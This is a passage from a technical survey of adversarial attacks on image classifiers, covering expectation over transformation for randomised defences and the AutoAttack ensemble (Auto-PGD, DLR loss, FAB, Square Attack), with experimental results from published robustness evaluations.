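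One of the nine defences, stochastic activation pruning, switches off neurons at random, with probabilities that depend on their activity. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 draws at every step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. At the larger budget, accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an image as a success only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. The attack worked even though the identity is not exact here. A change to the image also changes which neurons the defence is likely to switch off, and the averaged gradient leaves that effect out.

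Athalye and colleagues used PGD for ℓ∞ budgets and the Carlini-Wagner objective for ℓ2.

### What to average

The turtle attack averages log-probabilities, while the formula for randomised defences averages probabilities. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran the attack on activation pruning in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Their appendix describes the attack as lowering the margin between two logits, with the gradient averaged over 10 draws.

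These choices lead to different searches when the draws disagree. Suppose a two-class model gives an altered image a margin of −1 on nine draws, where it is slightly wrong, and a margin of 12 on a tenth, where it is confidently right. The table shows how strongly each draw influences the averaged gradient, measured by how fast the draw's contribution changes with its margin.

| What the attack averages | Each draw with margin −1 | The draw with margin 12 |
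|---|---|---|
| Logits, followed by one Carlini-Wagner loss | 1 | 1 |
| A separate Carlini-Wagner loss for each draw, κ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability of the wrong class | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.20 | 0.000006 |

Suppose the model misclassifies an image under nine of ten sampled transformations and confidently classifies it correctly under the tenth. An attack that averages the probabilities puts almost all its effort into the nine, because softmax is nearly flat where the model is confident. Averaging a separate Carlini-Wagner loss for each transformation makes the attack ignore the nine and work only on the tenth. That average reaches zero only when the model misclassifies the image under every sampled transformation.

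Averaging the logits first gives a mean margin of 0.3, so the search continues even though the model misclassifies nine of the ten draws. If the tenth draw had a margin of 8, the mean would be −0.1 and the search would stop lowering the margin while the model still classified that draw correctly. Which average suits an evaluation depends on the model's decision rule, since the image in the table is classified correctly by averaging logits but not by majority vote.

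### The combined attack

To combine the two methods, the attacker replaces the Carlini-Wagner loss with its average over m draws, r₁ to rₘ:

$$\min_{v}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \frac{c}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x', r_j), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1)$$

Here f(x′, rⱼ) is the loss that the model gives on draw rⱼ. The distance compares the images before any random transformation, because that is where the attacker makes the change. (The turtle attack measured distance after rendering, as a viewer would see it.) The full procedure is:

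1. Choose a starting value of c, and set v so that x′ equals the original image.
2. Sample m new draws.
3. Run x′ through the model once for each draw, and average the losses.
4. Add the squared distance, compute the gradient with respect to v, and take one step with Adam.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of iterations. At intervals, test x′ on separate draws, and save it if it fools the model often enough and lies closer to the original than any image saved so far.
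6. Lower c if this round produced a successful image and raise it if not, then start another round from the original image.
7. After the last round, test the closest saved image on fresh draws, and report its distance together with the share of draws it fools.

Step 2 needs new draws each time because a search that reuses a small fixed set can overfit to it. Athalye and colleagues found that the developers of one random-resizing defence had used an attack with this fault.

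The separate tests in steps 5 and 7 guard against lucky successes. The original attack saves any image that produces a wrong label, which is safe when the model always gives the same image the same label. But if each image fools a randomised model on only 1% of draws, a search that checks one draw per iteration will almost certainly record a success within 1,000 iterations. It will then save a nearly harmless image, lower c and report too short a distance. Even with several draws per check, the search selects an image from many candidates, so only draws not used to choose it give an unbiased failure rate.

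### Why a new draw can undo the result

With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary, which is enough against a deterministic model. In a randomised model, the boundary moves with each random draw, so an image at the boundary's average position will often be classified correctly.

A larger κ pushes the image farther past the boundary than the draws usually move it. If the attack averages logits, κ sets the mean margin at the final image. If the margin also follows a normal distribution across draws, with standard deviation s, the chances are as follows.

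| κ | Chance that one new draw is wrong | Chance that ten new draws are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| s | 84% | 18% |
| 2s | 98% | 79% |
| 3s | 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring extra confidence means the attack must change the image more. In a linear model whose average margin at the original image is 5s, setting κ to 2s makes the change 40% larger. The minimum distance for a randomised model therefore depends on the failure rate allowed, and a distance reported without κ or a failure rate is hard to interpret.

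If the attack instead averages a separate loss for each draw, any draw that the model still classifies correctly keeps pushing the image away from the original, even at κ = 0. How far it pushes depends on c and on how often such draws appear in the sample.

### Three early uses

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, built a network from blocks that each contain several interchangeable channels with different weights. A switch picks one channel per block at random whenever the network runs, so two blocks of 30 channels each give 900 paths. Their ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 100 iterations in each of 10 rounds of the search over c, and their version of EOT averaged 10 gradients.

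They varied the strength of the Carlini-Wagner attack through κ and reported success rates at each setting without a perturbation budget, but their ℓ∞ results do have budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD produced the attacker's chosen label on 51.1% of attempts and PGD with the margin loss on 54.5%, while the other randomised defences in the comparison failed every time. Across the defences, EOT raised success rates only slightly.

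Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, tested CIFAR-10 networks that add random noise at test time. They used EOT for these networks and ran the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack for 60 iterations, but they list neither the number of draws nor κ among the settings. They set a limit of 0.83 for bounded ℓ2 attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy under 20-step ℓ2 PGD | Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack |
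|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in ℓ2 | 52% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 33% |
| Uniform noise | 36% | 53% |

Araujo and colleagues concluded that noise protects better than adversarial training against attacks that minimise the change to the image. But PGD fooled the uniform-noise network on 64% of images within its budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on only 47%. Unless the Carlini-Wagner attack faced a stricter limit, it must have missed adversarial examples that exist. New noise may have made the network classify adversarial images near the decision boundary correctly again, which would also explain why the same attack fooled the deterministic network on every image.

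Du, Yan and colleagues (2020) combined the methods differently in *RAIN*. Their defence keeps one randomly chosen pixel from every block of four, shifts the smaller image by a random amount and enlarges it with a neural network. In their list of settings, they describe EOT as averaging finished adversarial examples over 40 queries, but elsewhere they give the usual identity for gradients.

Averaging finished examples can fail where averaging gradients works. For the coin-tossing model, the shortest change is (−0.2, 0) on heads and (0, −0.2) on tails. Their average, (−0.1, −0.1), leaves a margin of 0.5 on both heads and tails, so it fools the model on neither. Averaging does the most harm to an attack that stops at the boundary. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would move the first input by −0.5 on heads and the second by −0.5 on tails. The average of these changes, (−0.25, −0.25), still fools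 the model on both.

The ImageNet results fit this pattern. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 52.3% without EOT and 25.5% with it, while PGD with EOT at 8/255 in ℓ∞ reduced accuracy to 0%. The two attacks use different norms, but the Carlini-Wagner attack has no distance limit, so the remaining 25.5% probably reflects a weak search. The averaging was unusual, and each search had only 40 iterations.

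The weak search also made the defence appear to add more to other protection than it did. When Du and colleagues put RAIN in front of an adversarially trained network, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack with EOT rose from 34.9% to 47.3%. Under PGD with EOT and the same number of iterations, it rose only from 36.1% to 36.3%.

### How many draws are enough

An average over a few draws is a noisy estimate of the gradient. Suppose one component of the gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging m draws divides the standard deviation by √m, so the estimate has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.1√m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The last column shows the number of gradients needed to attack one image with nine search rounds of 1,000 iterations.

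| Draws per step | Chance of the correct sign | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 9,000 |
| 20 | 67% | 180,000 |
| 100 | 84% | 900,000 |
| 400 | 98% | 3,600,000 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. With one draw, the sign of the gradient estimate is correct only slightly more than half the time. With 400 draws, a test on 1,000 images requires computing 3.6 billion gradients.

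The number of draws needed depends heavily on the ratio of mean to noise, so no single number suits every defence. If the component's mean were 1 instead of 0.1, four draws would give the correct sign 98% of the time.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the gradient varied in several randomised networks. The standard deviation was 0.03 for activation pruning, 0.64 for Gaussian noise and 0.80 for their own network with 900 paths. The average share of plain PGD attacks that failed rose in the same order, from 29% to 40% and 70%. The share was also 29% for an unprotected network, so activation pruning made almost no difference. Attacks failed more often on networks with noisier gradients, but this comparison cannot separate real robustness from gradient masking, because both would produce the same order.

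They settled on 10 draws after a pilot test found no significant gain from more. That is weak evidence that 10 draws give an accurate gradient. In the example above, going from 10 draws to 20 raises the chance of a correct sign only from 62% to 67%, a gain that a small experiment could easily miss.

### Can more steps replace more draws?

An attack can also average across steps. If each step uses one new draw and moves the image only slightly, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel over many steps. In the example with mean 0.1, a single step that averages 400 gradients moves the component in the right direction 98% of the time. Taking 400 tiny sign steps, each with one gradient, gives a net movement in the right direction about 94% of the time, provided the true gradient hardly changes along the way.

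Gao and colleagues tested this in practice on five published attacks that averaged over random samples. They used one sample per step instead, and adjusted the number of steps and sometimes the step size. Two of the targets, the discontinuous activation and the statistical detector, are not randomised classifiers, but the original attacks on them used random noise to estimate gradients.

| Target | Original steps × samples | Success | Steps with one sample | Success |
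|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Averaging was hardly necessary for the attacks, and most of them used far fewer gradients without it. For random cropping, removing it required reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. Gao and colleagues also found elsewhere that attacks with one draw per step worked best with small steps, while attacks with EOT needed larger ones.

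Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures and ran targeted PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞, judging success by a majority vote over 500 predictions. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, plain PGD performed well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, however, PGD succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and 10 draws per step, but on only 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, although both attacks computed 1,000 gradients per image.

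Counting gradients this way understates one practical advantage of EOT. An attacker with enough memory can compute 10 draws in parallel but must take steps one after another, so the attack with 100 steps can finish much sooner.

These experiments mostly concern PGD, but the Carlini-Wagner attack also averages gradients across steps, because Adam follows their running mean. At Adam's usual setting, and if the noise is independent from step to step, that mean is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 gradients. The attack on activation pruning used Adam, which may help explain why it remained just as effective when Gao and colleagues cut the draws from 10 to one. Extra steps improve only the gradient, so the attacker still needs many draws to measure how often the finished image fools the model.

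Gao and colleagues also give a reason why many of these defences contain so little useful randomness. For high accuracy, the model has to give nearly the same answer for every random draw, but a model that ignores the randomness gets no protection from it. They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker may shift the input by 1.

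| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of correct predictions that survive | Share of all inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, original decision boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, boundary refitted to noisy inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Refitted boundary and a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the third column, where the noise seems to help until the defender recovers the lost accuracy. The last column is the product of the previous two and gives robust accuracy over all test images. By that measure, the noise never helps at this budget and only removes fragile predictions from the set of correct ones.

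The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.25. Before the network was trained on noisy images, a targeted attack with 20 draws per step succeeded on only 1.1% of images, but the network's accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on noisy images raised accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, found no benefit from EOT on a network whose training rewarded consistent answers across draws. Their adversarially trained network adds noise to an internal layer and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. On CIFAR-10, 100-step PGD left 54.0% accuracy without averaging, 54.4% with 10 draws per step and 54.6% with either 50 or 100. Changing the attack made more difference than adding draws. Accuracy fell to 51.0% when they counted an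 image as robust only if it survived six different attacks, several of which used a margin loss.

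## AutoAttack: four attacks and the worst result

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if four different attacks all fail on it. The attacks run with the same settings on every model, and the user chooses only the norm and the budget ε. Croce and Hein designed it because many published evaluations had overstated robustness. They traced the errors to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and testing with PGD alone.

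Two of the four components are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with different losses. The other two are FAB, a minimum-norm attack like the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradients.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps cross the allowed region quickly but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while small steps may reach only the nearest peak. Croce and Hein found that with most fixed step sizes the loss stopped rising after a few iterations, so running the attack longer achieved little. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

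The first step has size 2ε, which in ℓ∞ is enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and combines it with the previous move:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\right)$$

η is the current step size, and Π again returns the image to the allowed region. The last term is momentum, which reduces zigzagging. If a pixel value rose by 8 units in the previous iteration and the new PGD step would lower it by 8, the value falls by only 4.

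The attack reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

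The attack keeps its initial step size only if at least 17 of the first 22 iterations increase the loss. The condition on the highest loss is also necessary, because a search could climb in nine small steps, fall back in the tenth and repeat this cycle indefinitely, increasing the loss in 90% of its steps without reaching a new high.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss and continues from there. A shorter step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best image found so far. An attack that halves its step at each of the first seven checkpoints finishes with steps of ε/64.

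The checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its first step size until iteration 220. The loss rises more slowly at first than in a shorter run but ends higher. Croce and Hein leave only the number of iterations in Auto-PGD for the user to choose, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

### The DLR loss

One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, which Croce and Hein introduced to remove the effect of the logits' scale. Let z_y be the correct class's logit, and let z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on be all the logits in decreasing order. The loss is

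$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator, with the minus sign, is the margin loss. Dividing by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits cancels any factor that multiplies every logit.

Suppose the logits are (10, 8, 5, 1) and the first class is correct. The margin loss is 8 − 10 = −2, and DLR is −2/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives (1000, 800, 500, 100) and doesn't change the prediction. The margin loss becomes −200, but DLR is still −200/500 = −0.4.

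The cross-entropy gradient vanishes in the same example. That gradient is a weighted sum with one term for each wrong class:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. With the original logits, the closest rival's weight is about 0.118. After the multiplication, the computer rounds every wrong class's probability to zero, as it did with defensive distillation, so every weight is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

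Multiplying the logits by 100 does not stop PGD with the margin loss, because this lengthens the gradient without changing its direction, and PGD uses only the direction. Croce and Hein were concerned that a more extreme rescaling could cause numerical problems for the margin loss too.

For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive once the prediction is wrong. An attack can also raise a negative DLR by increasing the denominator. If the third logit in the example falls from 5 to 3, DLR rises from −0.4 to about −0.29, although the margin stays at 2. So a higher DLR does not always mean that the image is closer to the decision boundary.

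AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the loss would then be −(10 − 5)/(10 − 5) = −1 and would stay at −1 as long as the ranking held, so its gradient would be zero. Including the fourth logit changes the loss to −5/7 and lets it vary.

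Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 deterministic models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six were PGD with and without momentum, each at three step sizes. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts, and used the untargeted losses. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step attack that was most often the strongest.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
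|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR lowered the average by more than four points, while replacing the fixed step with Auto-PGD's rule lowered it by less than two. The two losses were close on average, but when Croce and Hein took the best attack for each, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

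Auto-PGD did worse than PGD with a fixed step size mainly on models with signs of gradient masking, where steps of 2ε worked best. Steps that large repeatedly move the image across the allowed region, so the attack behaves more like a random search partly guided by the gradient.

### FAB: tracking the decision boundary

Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the network as linear. DeepFool stops once it finds a misclassified input, but FAB keeps looking for one closer to the original image.

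In AutoAttack's targeted version, each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the logits and gradients at the current image, and use them to approximate the boundary between the correct class and the target class as a flat surface.
2. Find the point on that surface closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original image. Both must have valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, plus a small overshoot to help cross the real boundary. The original image's point gets a weight of at most 0.1.
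4. If the new image fools the model, save it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original image and continue from there.

After the last iteration, FAB briefly searches the line between the original image and the closest adversarial example it has found for an even closer one.

Model A from the earlier two-input example shows why step 3 uses two points. Its boundary is a straight line, and the shortest adversarial change, (−0.12, −0.16), has length 0.2. Suppose the search has reached the change (−0.2, 0), which leaves a margin of 0.4. The nearest point on the boundary is then (−0.248, −0.064), at a distance of 0.256 from the original image. Giving the boundary point nearest the original image a weight of 0.1 moves the result to about (−0.235, −0.074), at a distance of 0.246. After the move back and one more iteration, the distance is 0.232. These figures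 leave out the overshoot. Each round removes some of the sideways movement that makes the change longer than necessary.

The original, untargeted version of FAB compares the boundaries with all the wrong classes and picks the nearest. This requires a gradient for every class in every iteration, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits, and any wrong label still counts as a success.

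FAB has no step size to tune, and the scale of the logits does not affect it. It estimates the distance to the boundary as a difference of logits divided by the size of that difference's gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the estimate. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, at 8/255 in ℓ∞. PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% accuracy at both step sizes they tried. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

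Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five ℓ2 budgets each, robust accuracy was 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack took 3,691 seconds and FAB took 1,209. Running FAB with a hundred restarts lowered average robust accuracy only to 35.6% and took ten times as long.

Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, FAB returns a distance. AutoAttack tests robustness at a single budget, ε, so it counts FAB's result as a success only if that distance is at most ε.

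### Square Attack: random changes without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack that needs only the model's scores for each class. It makes a random change to the image and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The attack never computes a gradient, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

In ℓ∞, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses a random direction for each colour channel, and shifts all of that channel's values in the square by 2ε in that direction. Clipping the changes to the budget leaves each of these values exactly ε above or below the original, unless it reaches the minimum or maximum pixel value first.

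The squares shrink during the search. In AutoAttack, each square starts by covering 80% of the image, and its area halves at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, the sides shrink from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and finally 4.

Square changes work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the filter's whole area. A four-by-four square contains four three-by-three areas, while a two-by-eight rectangle with the same number of pixels contains none.

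Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, at ε = 0.05. The full attack needed 73 queries per image on average. Changing scattered pixels instead of a square of the same number of pixels raised this to 339, and starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it to 91. On VGG-16-BN, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images.

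The ℓ2 version must keep the total length of the perturbation within ε, so it cannot change each region independently. It removes the change from one part of the image to allow a larger change in another.

Square Attack is most useful against gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. On another masked MNIST model, a single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.6%, while PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reach 5.0%.

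On models without much gradient masking, the attack is usually weaker than those that follow gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 66.63% accuracy under this attack and 59.53% under the full ensemble.

### Fixed settings and one success

AutoAttack's standard mode runs its components in this order:

| Component | Setting |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 iterations |
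| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, and each later attack runs only on the images that remain. The final robust accuracy is the share of test images that survive all four. It can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks may break different images. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 29.73% under targeted Auto-PGD, 29.10% under FAB and 26.93% under the full ensemble.

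If every attack fails on an image, AutoAttack runs 1,000 iterations of Auto-PGD, 900 iterations of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack on it. This takes about 9,700 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. A Carlini-Wagner attack with nine search rounds of 1,000 iterations takes about 18,000.

Croce and Hein switched DLR and FAB to their targeted versions in August 2020. In their comparison, targeted Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.48 percentage points. The targeted attack tries each candidate class separately, while the untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The targeted version also used more computation, with nine runs instead of five. On MNIST the untargeted version was often better, but Square Attack beat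 both on most models.

### Two models that need different attacks

Two of the deterministic CIFAR-10 models in the 2020 tests, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues, show the benefit of including different kinds of attack in the ensemble. The ℓ∞ budget for both was 0.031.

| Attack | Atzmon and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 79.67% | 39.99% |
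| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four | 40.22% | 18.50% |

The model by Atzmon and colleagues produces such large logits that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD, which restored the gradient and greatly lowered the measured accuracy. AutoAttack's other three attacks do not depend on that gradient, and each made the model misclassify many more images.

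Xiao and colleagues used an activation called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the network's output jumps. FAB uses the gradient to predict where the decision boundary lies, and it did not fool this model on any image. Square Attack only compares scores before and after each change, so the jumps affect it less.

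The ensemble still overstated this model's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 test images fell to 8.0%, less than half the ensemble's figure. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

Each of the four attacks did much worse than another on at least one model. The next table gives each attack's largest shortfall, which is the number of points by which a model's robust accuracy under that attack exceeded its robust accuracy under the strongest of the four on the same model.

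| Component | Model | Accuracy left | Strongest component left | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 points |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | Pang and colleagues, 2019 | 88.55% | 0.01% | 88.5 points |

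Croce and Hein give Square Attack's largest shortfall as 70 points, but that figure covers only the models in their main comparison. The 2019 model appears in their appendix, with a budget of 0.02.

Targeted Auto-PGD was by far the most reliable of the four attacks. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, the ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported, and the reductions were large enough to change how several defences ranked.

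### What the later components add

The value of running all four attacks depends heavily on the model. In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images AutoAttack had broken after each stage. They tested three adversarially trained networks and one with masking, which uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues. The table compares the network with masking to one of the adversarially trained networks, a WideResNet-28-10. The budget was 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the times are cumulative.

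| Components run so far | WideResNet: images broken | Time | Masked network: images broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| Plus targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| Plus targeted FAB | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| Plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the running time and broke no further images. The results were almost the same on the other two adversarially trained networks. On the masked network, Square Attack broke another 10.9% of the images after the first three components had finished.

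Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full ensemble for cases where the evaluator suspects gradient masking. This saves time when someone retests a familiar kind of network. The advice is harder to apply to a new defence, because the evaluator may not know that it masks gradients until Square Attack succeeds where the others fail.

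They also found that EOT made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about how well EOT works, because their four networks are deterministic, and averaging repeated gradients of a deterministic model gives the same gradient.

Targeted Auto-PGD requires a lot of computation because it runs once for each target. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity propose a substitute that requires less. Their best version is a single untargeted run that takes its initial gradient from cross-entropy, pushes the image away from the tenth-ranked class for a few steps, and then follows the untargeted DLR loss.

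The table gives the robust accuracy of two networks with the same WideResNet design under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with the run time in seconds in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% (272) | 37.43% (648) |
| Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR | 68.23% (276) | 32.52% (647) |
| The combined run | 67.44% (275) | 31.40% (648) |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 67.29% (1,938) | 31.28% (3,294) |

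The combined run came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack on both networks and took about a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on TinyImageNet. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested only robust networks of this ordinary kind, so their results do not show whether the substitute would be as dependable on models like the one by Xiao and colleagues.

### The plus and rand modes

Croce and Hein (2020) list two further modes in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their software. One of these, plus mode, is for deterministic models and takes more computation than standard mode. It runs all four standard attacks and adds untargeted versions of FAB and of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Each untargeted attack that uses gradients has five restarts. Most published figures come from standard mode, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, has used since October 2020.

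Rand mode is for randomised models and contains only two attacks, untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR. Each runs once and uses EOT, averaging the gradient over 20 draws at every step. The user has to select this mode, although since September 2021 the software has automatically checked for models that standard mode may not suit.

Croce and Hein left FAB out because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily undo the misclassification. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same problem at κ = 0, but FAB has no confidence parameter to push the image further past the boundary.

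Rand mode also omits Square Attack, although Croce and Hein adapted it for one of the randomised models in their 2020 tests. The adapted version accepted a change only if the loss improved on average over 20 draws. Because each decision then required 20 passes through the network, they cut the search from 5,000 iterations to 1,000.

### Nine results on randomised models

The 2020 tests included nine results for randomised defences on CIFAR-10. They came from six models, because Croce and Hein tested three of them at two budgets.

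Wang, Shi and Osher built an ensemble of networks with random noise. Yang and colleagues' ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net with and without adversarial training. The other three models, by Grathwohl and colleagues, are versions of one classifier called JEM. The number in each version's name is the number of noisy refinement steps it applies to the image before classifying it.

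The table gives robust accuracy in ℓ∞. The ensemble column combines all the attacks that Croce and Hein ran on each model.

| Model | Budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Ensemble | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shi and Osher | 8/255 | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% | 51.48% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 40.8% |
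| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 11.69% | 15.88% | 9.92% | 47.6% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 9.15% | 13.85% | 8.15% | 41.8% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 7.19% | 12.63% | 6.36% | 19.8% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 49.10% | 52.55% | 47.97% | 72.6% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 46.08% | 49.71% | 45.49% | 67.1% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 42.98% | 47.74% | 42.55% | 50.8% |

In every case, the ensemble's figure was 5.9 to 37.7 points lower than the original paper's. The JEM figures in the last column are approximate because Croce and Hein had to estimate them from results at other budgets.

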